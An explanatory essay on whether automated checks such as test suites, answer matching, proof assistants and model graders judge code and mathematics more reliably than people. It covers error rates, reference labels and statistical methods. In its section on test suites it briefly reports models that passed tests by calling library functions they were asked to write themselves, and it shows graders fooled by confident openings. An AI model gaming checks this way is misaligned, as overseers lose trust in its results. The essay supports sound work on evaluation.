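# Whether automated evaluation is more reliable than human judgment for the correctness of code and mathematics

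## What does it mean to check that code or mathematics is correct?

Automated evaluation uses software to decide whether a program does what it should, or whether a piece of mathematics is right. The software may run the program on chosen inputs, compare an answer with a stored one, or check a proof step by step. People traditionally did this work by reading, and still do much of it. The claim at issue is that the software is wrong less often than a competent person checking the same work.

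Much now depends on that claim. Companies compare language models by their scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a family (Lite, Verified and Pro) in which a model must write patches, or proposed code changes, for real software projects. Automated tests decide whether each patch passes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within one year.

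Developers also use the results of these checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training shifts it toward the attempts that score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, favours scores that a program can compute because they don't depend on a human or "another neural network that can be fooled". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, unit tests and proof checking among the fields suited to this method, and describes its key advantage as avoiding the errors of a learned scoring model. If a check passes wrong work during training, the model learns to produce more of it.

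Mathematicians face the same question about theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is more than any human can digest. A day later, the communities around the proof-checking software declared full confidence in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026).

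### Correctness and specification

Correctness is objective only in relation to a specification, which states what a program must do or what a theorem says. A program is functionally correct if its output satisfies the specification for every input. Computer scientists distinguish partial correctness, which requires any answer the program returns to be right, from total correctness, which also requires the program to always return an answer. A program that runs forever on every input is therefore partially correct but not totally correct. A proof is correct if it establishes the stated theorem from accepted axioms.

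Sorting a list of numbers is the standard small example. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, specifies it in two parts. A function *f* is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list *L*:

- *f*(*L*) is in order, and
- *f*(*L*) is a permutation of *L*, so that it holds the same elements as the input.

A sorting function must return a list that is in order and has the same elements as its input. Neither requirement is enough alone, because a function that always returns the empty list meets the first and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Repeated elements must be kept too. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, a correct function returns both 1s, both 3s and all three 5s. A function that drops duplicates returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, which is in order but is missing four elements.

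Checking correctness means checking both whether the work meets the stated requirement and whether that requirement states what people want. Automated checks address the first. Even the requirement that a list be "in order" can be defined in more than one way. A textbook chapter on insertion sort gives one definition that compares each element with its neighbour and another that compares any two positions in the list, and students prove the two equivalent. An earlier version of the chapter, *Insertion Sort* on Princeton's website, explains that software can check a proof that a program satisfies its specification, but nobody can prove that the specification is the right one. Writing the specification in two different ways is a precaution against mistakes.

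### Four automated checks

A test suite is a set of inputs with expected results. Software automatically runs a program on each input and compares the output with the expected result. The list of eleven digits above, with its sorted version, would be one test in a suite for a sorting function. For SWE-bench Verified, the software applies a model's patch to a Python project and runs the project's tests. The patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and doesn't break any that passed before.

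Passing a test suite shows that a program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite. To conclude that the program is correct, one has to assume that it also works on untested inputs and that the expected results are themselves right. People choose the inputs and the expected results, along with details that are easy to overlook. Anthropic's guide describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, that told the model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Even when inputs are generated by the thousand, someone has to choose what kind to generate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of relu, a function that returns zero for every negative number. Random negative inputs cannot distinguish a correct relu program from one that always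 returns zero.

Tests of a program's output also don't show how the program produced it. *TritonRL* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast routines for graphics processors, reports that some models called ready-made library functions when the task was to write a custom routine, and passed the tests because the output was correct.

In answer matching, software compares a final answer with a stored answer key. For mathematics problems, the software in *Learning to Correct* (2026) extracts the last boxed expression from the model's output, normalizes it, and checks whether it is equivalent to the key. The attempt earns 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The software ignores everything before the box, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer passes. The method assumes that the key is right and that a right answer is good evidence of sound work. It cannot judge a proof, because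 the conclusion is known in advance and only the reasoning is in doubt.

In answer matching, people choose the key, the required format and the rules for which expressions count as equal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3. Zhu and colleagues warn that a looser checker, which only searches for the key somewhere in the response, has to handle a "not" in front of the answer and responses that list every possible answer.

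A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people or models write a theorem and its proof so that a machine can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The guarantee depends on the kernel, a small part of the program that performs the final check. For the sorting function, the theorem is that the function satisfies both parts of the specification for every list. This includes lists longer than any computer could hold, so the proof assistant does not need to run the function on a sample of lists.

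This check assumes that the kernel has no fault that lets a false proof through, that the axioms are consistent, and that the formal statement (the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language) means what its readers think. Most of the human choice is in the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a small oversight can make that statement wrong. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement does not prove it, but Lean would reject any attempted proof.

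The verification of the Riemann Hypothesis divided the work between experts and software. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Software compiled the code, confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and checked the proof.

The remaining automated check is the model grader, a language model that reads code or a proof and judges whether it is correct. People choose the model and write its instructions, often as a rubric. A model grader needs neither an answer key nor a formal language, and it can read the ordinary prose in which people write most mathematics. Its users assume that the model can follow the argument and that the style of the writing does not affect its judgment. But Cai and colleagues cite work in which model graders accepted between 35%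 and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

A model grader is automated in that no person takes part when it runs, but its output is a judgment. When a program fails a test, anyone can compare the expected result for that input with the actual one and see that they differ. When a kernel rejects a step, the step breaks a written rule of inference. A model grader's verdict comes from learned numerical weights, and confirming it requires examining the work again by some other means. Anthropic's guide says such graders are non-deterministic and need calibration against human graders. Hindustan Times similarly contrasts AI models, which it calls "fuzzy and statistical", with the older, strictly literal software that checks proofs.

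The track record of one kind of check is not evidence about another kind. Decades of sound verdicts from proof assistants do not show that a language model reads proofs well, and a model grader's mistakes do not count against test suites. Many working systems combine different kinds of check, which makes it harder to measure the reliability of each. In the system that Cai and colleagues study, a rule-based checker matches answers and a small language model rechecks some of the answers the checker rejected, so an error rate for the whole system would not show which component had erred.

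### Human checks

People check code mainly through review. Before a patch enters a software project, another programmer reads it, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers may run the program, but they mostly read the code, relying more on a report of the fault and their own knowledge of the project than on a complete specification. This makes their verdicts harder to define precisely than a test result, but it also lets them notice when the request itself was a mistake, which a test suite based on that request cannot reveal.

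In research mathematics, a journal editor sends a paper to specialist referees, who decide for themselves how closely to follow each step. Most other readers rely on trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* observes that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. "Experts have checked it" can therefore mean anything from a line-by-line reading to trust in the author or journal. Exam grading is more tightly regulated. The examiner has a mark scheme, which is a kind of specification, and usually gives partial credit, so a grade carries more information than a pass or a fail.

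Anthropic's guide describes human grading as "gold standard quality" but slow and expensive. A comparison between people and machines can't assume that human grading is the gold standard, because that is part of what it has to test, though the assumption is a reasonable working rule for someone building a chatbot test. Counting errors requires a reference label, which is a verdict treated as true. If the label is one person's opinion, the count leaves out that person's errors.

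### Errors, repeatability and quality

Any of these checks can pass work that is wrong, which is a false acceptance, or fail work that is right, which is a false rejection. A model grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer because of a confident opening phrase. The checker that rejects 12/36 makes a false rejection. Cai and colleagues treat the two as separate rates, because a check can do well on one and badly on the other.

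An automated checker can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Enthusiasts for automated checking tend to worry only about the first error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, describes solutions that pass without being correct as the only way its method can fail. But false rejection is common in answer matching. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based system had marked wrong were right. Rejection by a proof assistant is less conclusive, because a proof that fails to compile may rest on a sound idea with a step left out, and its author can fill the gap and try again.

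Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the specification used. Suppose a test suite for the sorting function contains no list with repeated elements. The program that drops duplicates passes every test, and someone who treated the suite as the specification would call it correct. Under the two-part specification, its pass is a false acceptance.

Software has a clear advantage in repeatability, which means giving the same verdict on the same work each time. People are often inconsistent, and two referees may disagree about the same proof. But a repeatable verdict is not always accurate. A test with a wrong expected result fails correct programs every time it runs. Some automated checks are not repeatable either. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to guard against "flaky" tests, whose results change from run to run, and to gather evidence of a model grader's accuracy and self-consistency.

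According to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and obtained the same export file, which rules out a fluke on one machine. Checking the proof with different software provides stronger evidence. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the code and that two independently written kernels accepted the full exported proof. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in the others, so their agreement is evidence that the logic is correct. It is evidence only of that, because every kernel would also have accepted a valid proof of a badly chosen statement.

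Correctness also differs from quality, which covers matters such as style, clarity and ease of maintenance. The boundary depends on what the specification includes. The two-part specification of sorting sets no limit on running time, so a function that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers is still correct, even though it is useless. If the specification included a time limit, exceeding it would be an error. Style and ease of maintenance are harder to put into a test. According to Anthropic's guide, developers usually rely on unit tests to check code's correctness and on a language model with a rubric to assess its quality.

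Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which Alpöge wrote of his own code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." Five days after the release, colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines written for readability and a compact one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original 17 million lines. The three versions are equally correct, but a mathematician who hopes to learn something would be unlikely to choose the longest.

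Human referees judge some things that a machine check does not. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician and former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that a journal considers whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on interest. Lean will certify even a trivial statement, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution of the Riemann Hypothesis, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. When International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared, the proof had passed its machine checks, but the institute had not decided on an award, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

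## What would show that an automated check is more reliable than a person?

To show that an automated check errs less often than a person, a study has to measure the error rates of both. The person and the check should judge the same items against the same specification, because otherwise one may get easier items. The reference label for each item has to come from a source independent of both. The study should report false acceptance and false rejection rates for both the person and the check, with the uncertainty of each rate.

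The reference label is the hardest of these to obtain. Software testers call a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect a "test oracle", and Barr, Harman and colleagues survey decades of attempts to build one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour, but real test oracles cannot, in general, be both.

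Where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal, unwritten expectations. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which correctness is a subjective human assessment, so this person is right by definition. On that view, no data could show that a check is more reliable than a person, so a fair comparison has to allow for the person being wrong.

### Agreement with people

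Many studies measure how often a checker agrees with human labels and treat the result as its accuracy. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember long tasks, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect. A model grader matched these labels 92.67% of the time, and the researchers reported this figure as its accuracy. That is reasonable if the human labels are nearly perfect, but it cannot show that the grader is more reliable than the people, because every disagreement is counted as the grader's mistake.

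Suppose a person misjudges 8% of items and a checker misjudges 2%, with each verdict a pass or a fail and the errors independent. They agree when both are right (0.92 × 0.98 = 90.16% of items) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.02 = 0.16%), so they agree on about 90.3% of items. Someone who took the person's labels as true would report an error rate of 9.7% for the checker, although its real rate is 2%. The table gives the same calculation for other checkers compared with the same person.

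| Checker | True error rate | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 92.0% |
| Errs independently of the person | 2% | 90.3% |
| Errs only on items the person also gets wrong | 2% | 94.0% |
| Errs independently of the person | 8% | 85.3% |
| Copies every verdict, including the errors | 8% | 100% |

This person is right 92% of the time, so a perfect checker would agree with them 92% of the time. A checker that agrees more often must share some of the person's errors, and the checker with the highest agreement is one of the two least accurate. An agreement figure can also fit a wide range of true error rates. If the human labels in *AMA-Bench* were wrong on 8% of items, a grader that agreed with 92.67% of the labels could be wrong on as few as 0.7% of items or as many as 15.3%.

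Agreement between two models is weaker evidence still, since models may learn the same mistakes. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, compared labels using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two judges always agree. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60. Kappa between people reached only 0.17. A researcher who validated one model against the other would have concluded that the labels were fairly reliable, even though people rarely agreed on them beyond chance. The items were not code or mathematics, where specifications are usually tighter, but the warning about method applies there too. The study proposes that researchers first measure agreement between people, and not score any judge against the labels until that agreement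 is good enough.

### Error rates and the share of accepted work that is right

Even accurate error rates don't directly answer what most users want to know, which is how far they can trust work that has passed. Let *p* be the share of submitted work that is right, *a* the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate. Out of everything submitted, the check accepts a share *p*(1 − *b*) that is right and a share (1 − *p*)*a* that is wrong. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore:

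*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose a check accepts 2% of wrong programs (*a*) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*b*), and is run on 10,000 programs. If half of the programs are correct, it accepts 4,750 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, so about 98% of what it accepts is correct. If only 1% are correct, the same check accepts 95 correct programs and 198 wrong ones, and the share falls to about 32%. To bring the share back to 98%, *a* would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one wrong program in 5,000.

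A developer who samples thousands of attempts at a very hard problem and keeps whatever passes is in the 1% case. A check that works well on homework may therefore be a poor filter for attempts at an open problem, even if its error rates are the same on both. Training a model against a check can also raise *a* itself.

Whether the checker or the person makes fewer errors can also depend on how much of the work is right. For example, a checker might pass 2% of wrong work and fail 5% of right work, while a person passes 8% of wrong work and fails 1% of right work. When half the work is right, the checker errs on 3.5% of items and the person on 4.5%. When 90% is right, the checker errs on 4.7% and the person on 1.7%. Their error rates are equal when 60% of the work is right. A single accuracy figure for each would not show this, and a study that reported only one kind of error could favour either,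 depending on which kind it reported.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, show that a test suite can reject most incorrect patches while also rejecting many correct ones. They had AI coding agents write test suites for 619 software tasks, then ran the suites on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches. The suites written with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches in an average task, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. A suite that rejected every patch would have a 100% rejection rate for incorrect patches, so that rate is of little use without the acceptance rate for correct ones.

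The same arithmetic affects benchmark scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the share of answers a model grader passes is a biased estimate of the share that are right, unless the grader is perfect. In the notation used here, the grader passes *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* of the answers. If *a* and *b* are known, rearranging gives the true share:

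*p* = (share passed − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The denominator is a measure of test quality called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a check whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. When *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies any errors in the estimates of *a* and *b*.

This correction works only if the error rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next, and Fiedler found that they may not. He had the model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. The 95% interval for the lower figure ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the grader may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. In the worst case, applying error rates measured on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. People's error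 rates may also differ between beginners' and experts' proofs, so a comparison of an automated check with a person supports a conclusion only about the kind of work that both judged.

Published evaluations often don't meet these requirements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that evaluations with model graders typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. It proposes having both people and the model grade a calibration set, from which researchers estimate *a* and *b*. This method can make a benchmark score more accurate, but it cannot show that the grader is more reliable than the people who supplied the labels, because it treats their labels as the truth.

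### Where reference labels come from

A researcher can create reference labels by planting a known error in a correct program or proof, then ask both the automated check and a person to judge the result. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with competition solutions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. Planting errors takes little work, produces labels that don't depend on either judge's verdict, and lets the researcher control the type of error. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. A swapped sign in a polished proof may be easier to find than a false belief that shapes the whole argument. The labels can also be wrong, because a change meant to break a program may leave its behaviour intact, and the original may contain a fault that nobody knew about. The study also needs labelled correct items, or it will measure only false acceptances.

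Labels can also come from a stronger check. Researchers can use a large test suite to label patches when studying a small one, or a proof assistant to label proofs when studying model graders. Such labels are easy to produce and repeatable, but they inherit any fault in the stronger check. Lu and colleagues labelled their patches with each task's official tests, after removing tasks whose tests looked weak or too tied to one solution. One remaining task concerned a setting in Caddy, a web server. An agent's suite accepted a list of addresses in any order, while the official tests checked the order. The suite also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests did not. The request for the fix mentioned neither requirement. The study counts both differences against the agent's suite, which is correct by the labels, but a reader of the request could reasonably conclude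 that the order of the addresses shouldn't matter.

Using a stronger check as the reference also limits the comparison to work that the check can judge. A study that uses a proof assistant for its labels excludes proofs that nobody has written in a formal language, and people and model graders may differ most on those proofs. This method also cannot compare the strongest available check with people, because that check's own verdicts would be the standard for judging it.

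Expert adjudication can cover almost anything, including prose proofs. Experts examine an item closely, with more time than the person under study had, and reach a verdict. Any mistakes they make become errors in the labels, and even careful experts disagree. When two annotators graded Ospanov and colleagues' planted-error solutions from 0 to 7, they gave the same mark to only 58% of them. Adjudicators who see the checker's report before deciding may also lean toward its verdict, which would make the labels less independent of the checker.

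Because expert time is expensive, researchers often adjudicate only the items on which two judges disagree. This misses every error the judges share. Suppose again that the person errs on 8% of items and the checker on 2%, and that the person also gets wrong every item the checker does. They disagree on 6% of items, and a perfect adjudicator sides with the checker every time. The measured error rates would be 6% for the person and 0% for the checker. If the checker always gave the same verdict as the person, there would be nothing to adjudicate and both would appear perfect.

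In medicine this practice is called discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix on the problems with it. An earlier draft of the guidance called the practice inadequate on its own for judging a new test against an imperfect standard, according to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade report in The Gray Sheet. The remedy is to also adjudicate a random sample of the items on which the judges agree.

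In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), Gohr, Lawn and colleagues had two people grade 65 student-style answers from 0 to 5, and one of the researchers then reviewed every disagreement to set the reference grades. The graders gave the same mark to only 21 answers (32.3%), though 72.3% of their marks were within one point of each other. Because the review covered all the other answers, errors shared by both graders could have gone unexamined in at most those 21. But both graders' marks went into the reference grades, so the researchers declined to report how closely each grader matched them, calling such figures meaningless. These grades therefore cannot be used to test whether software grades better than those two people.

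Errors that come to light years later avoid many of these problems. A user's bug report or a published correction to a proof concerns a natural error and doesn't depend on the original verdict. A researcher can run today's checker on the old work and see whether it catches what the reviewers missed. But people find errors mostly in work that many others use or read, so obscure work with undiscovered errors still counts as correct. The record also covers only work that was once accepted, so it contains no false rejections and none of the errors that the original reviewers caught. A checker tested only on the errors they missed would look better than the reviewers even if it missed most of what they had caught. And if a model grader was trained on text about the correction, its success would show memory more than checking.

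### Estimating errors without a reference label

Statisticians have also tried to estimate error rates without reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records that several observers had filled in, where nobody knew the true response. Their method uses a guess at the true answers to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to work out how likely each possible true answer is, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Methods of this kind are called latent-class models, because the true class of each item is hidden.

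The usual version assumes that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. For three checks, the chance that all of them pass an item is then:

*p*(1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)(1 − *b*₃) + (1 − *p*)*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃

Each of the eight patterns of passes and fails has a similar expression. The eight shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which are *p* and two error rates for each check. With only two checks, the data provide three numbers for five unknowns, so comparing a person only with a checker can't show which is wrong more often. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, a medical paper, argues for three observers for this reason.

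Independence is a strong assumption when two of the three are language models. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick patients. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of conditions and fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence. The model typically overestimated the share of sick patients that those two tests detected. The median bias was 9.4 percentage points, and in the worst 2.5% of cases it was almost 40 or more. The model also underestimated how often the other two tests correctly identified healthy people.

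The mechanism would be the same for code or proofs. When two model graders both miss a fault that a person finds, the analysis would class the work as probably correct and the person's finding as a false alarm. The graders' shared errors therefore raise their estimated accuracy and lower the person's. In the simulation, standard diagnostics identified the related pair in only 10% to 12% of cases, and in 50% to 65% they flagged the two unrelated tests instead. Allowing for shared errors in the statistical model adds more unknowns, and *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains that the data may then no longer determine a unique answer.

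Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, take a more cautious route and ask when agreement alone can place limits on accuracy. They prove two bounds:

- The average accuracy of a group of annotators is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with himself or herself. This assumes that one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right.
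- A model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the annotators' combined label. This assumes that, where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer.

If a model agrees with the annotators' majority verdict more often than the upper bound on their average accuracy, it is more accurate than the average annotator. For example, suppose three people each err independently on 8% of items and a checker errs on 2%. The upper bound on the people's average accuracy is about 95.0%. Their majority verdict is wrong on only 1.8% of items, and the checker agrees with it 96.3% of the time, so the checker passes the test. This proof requires labels from more than one person.

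The proof depends on an assumption about the model's errors that doesn't hold for a checker that has learned to copy people. Such a checker would agree with the majority on every item and appear to pass, even though it was wrong wherever the majority was. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to test the assumptions. Their trial asked people to name the most common colour or shape in an image, so the researchers could find the right answer by counting. A pass would also show only that the checker beat the average annotator, which is easier than beating an expert referee or a panel.

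### How many items a comparison needs

A check that makes no errors in a study may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. A hundred error-free trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials.

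For false acceptance, *n* counts only the wrong items. A study with 300 proofs, 30 of them wrong, can't show that the false acceptance rate is below about 10%, even if the checker catches all 30. The same bound applies to errors that a person and a checker share. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen items on which the two agreed and find no mistake, up to 1% of the agreed verdicts may still be wrong.

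Human studies tend to be small because careful reading is slow, so estimates of a person's reliability are often less certain than estimates of the software's. Software can judge thousands of items, but the results may not be independent. A thousand patches for the same bug will tend to pass or fail a faulty test together. Lu and colleagues had over 82,000 patches, but they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 619 tasks at random. On their strictest measure, a test suite had to reproduce the reported bug and give the right verdict on every patch for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites did this on 9.21% of tasks, with a 95% interval from 6.95% to 11.47%.

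A comparison is more sensitive when the person and the checker judge the same items, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those where one errs alone. With independent error rates of 8% and 2%, the person would err alone on about 78 items in 1,000 and the checker alone on about 18, a gap too large to put down to chance. Smaller gaps need more data. For example, the next-best agent on Lu and colleagues' strict measure, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 49 tasks (7.92%), against 57 for the agent ahead of it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

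### Combining checks

If a person and a machine can both check the work, evaluators can use both. Suppose one check misses 20% of wrong work, another misses 30%, and work passes only if both accept it. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of wrong work gets through. If they overlap fully, the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses, so 20% gets through and the weaker check adds nothing. Okkaoglu and colleagues use the same limit in their simulation, since two tests cannot miss more cases together than the better one misses alone.

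How much two checks' errors overlap can matter more than their error rates. When only 1% of the work is right, the earlier check with a 2% false acceptance rate and a 5% false rejection rate accepts work that is about 32% right. Requiring work to also pass a second check with the same rates and fully independent errors would cut false acceptances to 0.04%, and about 96% of the accepted work would be right. However, the pair would reject 9.75% of right work instead of 5%. If the second check made exactly the same errors as the first, the accepted work would still be about 32% right. To measure the overlap, a researcher has to run both checks on the same wrong items and count how many pass both.

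## How often do people misjudge code and proofs?

Researchers can measure how well people judge code by giving them programs with known faults and counting how many they find. The evidence for research mathematics is less direct, and comes mostly from errors found years after publication and from studies in which several people judged the same short proof.

### Known faults in code

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading a program with two ways of testing it. The subjects were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals, with ten years' experience on average, who developed ground software for satellites at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a bibliographic database, none longer than 365 lines. Together they contained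 34 known faults, most of them made during the programs' original development.

Each person examined three of the programs, using a different technique on each:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. They never ran the program.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without seeing the code, ran the program and compared its output with the specification.
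- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would together execute every statement in the code, and then compared the output with the specification.

On average, people found 50% of the known faults in a program. Individual results ranged from none to all, and each of the three groups (two of students, one of professionals) included someone who found no faults in a program that had at least six. Experience helped a little, as the most senior professionals (15 years on average) found 5.0 faults per program and the most junior found 3.9.

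Among the professionals, readers found the most faults, with 5.1 per program against 4.5 for functional testers and 3.3 for structural testers. The share of each program's faults that readers found was 16 percentage points higher than the testers' share (95% interval 9.9 to 22.1). Readers were also faster, finding 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. In the first group of students, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. In the second group, which had only 13 students, no technique did significantly better than another.

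Readers and testers also tended to find different faults. The text formatter, for example, filled an empty input buffer with the letter z, so it ignored any line of text that began with a z. A reader who notices the z in the code can ask what happens to such a line, but a tester has to think of typing a line that starts with z. Basili and Selby class this as an interface fault, in which one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it. A control fault makes the program follow the wrong execution path. One such fault in the plotting routine drew a point at the origin whether or not the data included it, which a tester could see on almost any graph. The table gives the share of each kind that people found, with students and professionals pooled.

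| Kind of fault | Number | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| All kinds | 34 | 54% | 55% | 41% |

A reader and a functional tester can therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If their misses were independent within each kind of fault, the two together would miss about 37% of interface faults and 19% of control faults, compared with the 53% and 57% that a reader alone missed.

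The testers in this experiment checked each output by eye rather than with software, and they missed many faults that way. Their inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they noticed only 70% of the visible ones. One fault was a spelling mistake in an error message, "word to long". In about 73% of the tests of that program, the message appeared and the tester did not report it. Software that compared the output with correct expected results would have caught every visible difference, which could have raised the testers' score from about 48% to 68%. It would not have caught the other 32% of faults, because the inputs never exposed them. Running more of the code would not have helped much either, because the inputs already executed 97% of the statements on average, and the share of statements executed did not correlate with the number of faults found.

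The professionals also thought they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found only 50%. Code readers judged their own performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and their results. Functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with their results.

A reviewer who finds only half of the faults can still reject more than half of the faulty programs, because one fault is enough to reject a program. If a reader has an even chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, a program with one fault passes half the time and a program with nine passes about once in 500. The 50% figure is therefore most relevant to work that is almost right. The experiment provides no false rejection rate, because every program was faulty and Basili and Selby did not report how often people complained about correct code.

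These results may not carry over to code written by language models. The programs were short and had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers. Models usually supply comments and a fluent explanation of the code, which could help a reviewer follow it or persuade the reviewer that it does something it doesn't. Real review also involves more than finding faults, and reviewers differ over what a project should accept. Maintainers have rejected some patches that a project had already merged when asked to review them.

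### Proofs that stood for years

In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step fails.

Kempe took out one region, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the region back. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so he only had to show that such a region can always get a colour. If its neighbours use three colours or fewer, at least one is free. If they use all four, Kempe tried to free one by starting at a neighbour and swapping two colours, such as red and blue, along a connected chain of regions. A single swap never gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

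The argument works when the region has four neighbours. When it has five, one colour appears twice among them, and Kempe sometimes needed two swaps to remove it from both places. Each swap works on its own, but Heawood drew a map on which the first swap changes the chain that the second relies on, so the colour still appears among the neighbours after both. From Kempe's argument he could prove only the weaker theorem that five colours are enough. Mathematicians did not prove the four-colour theorem until 1976, with the help of a computer.

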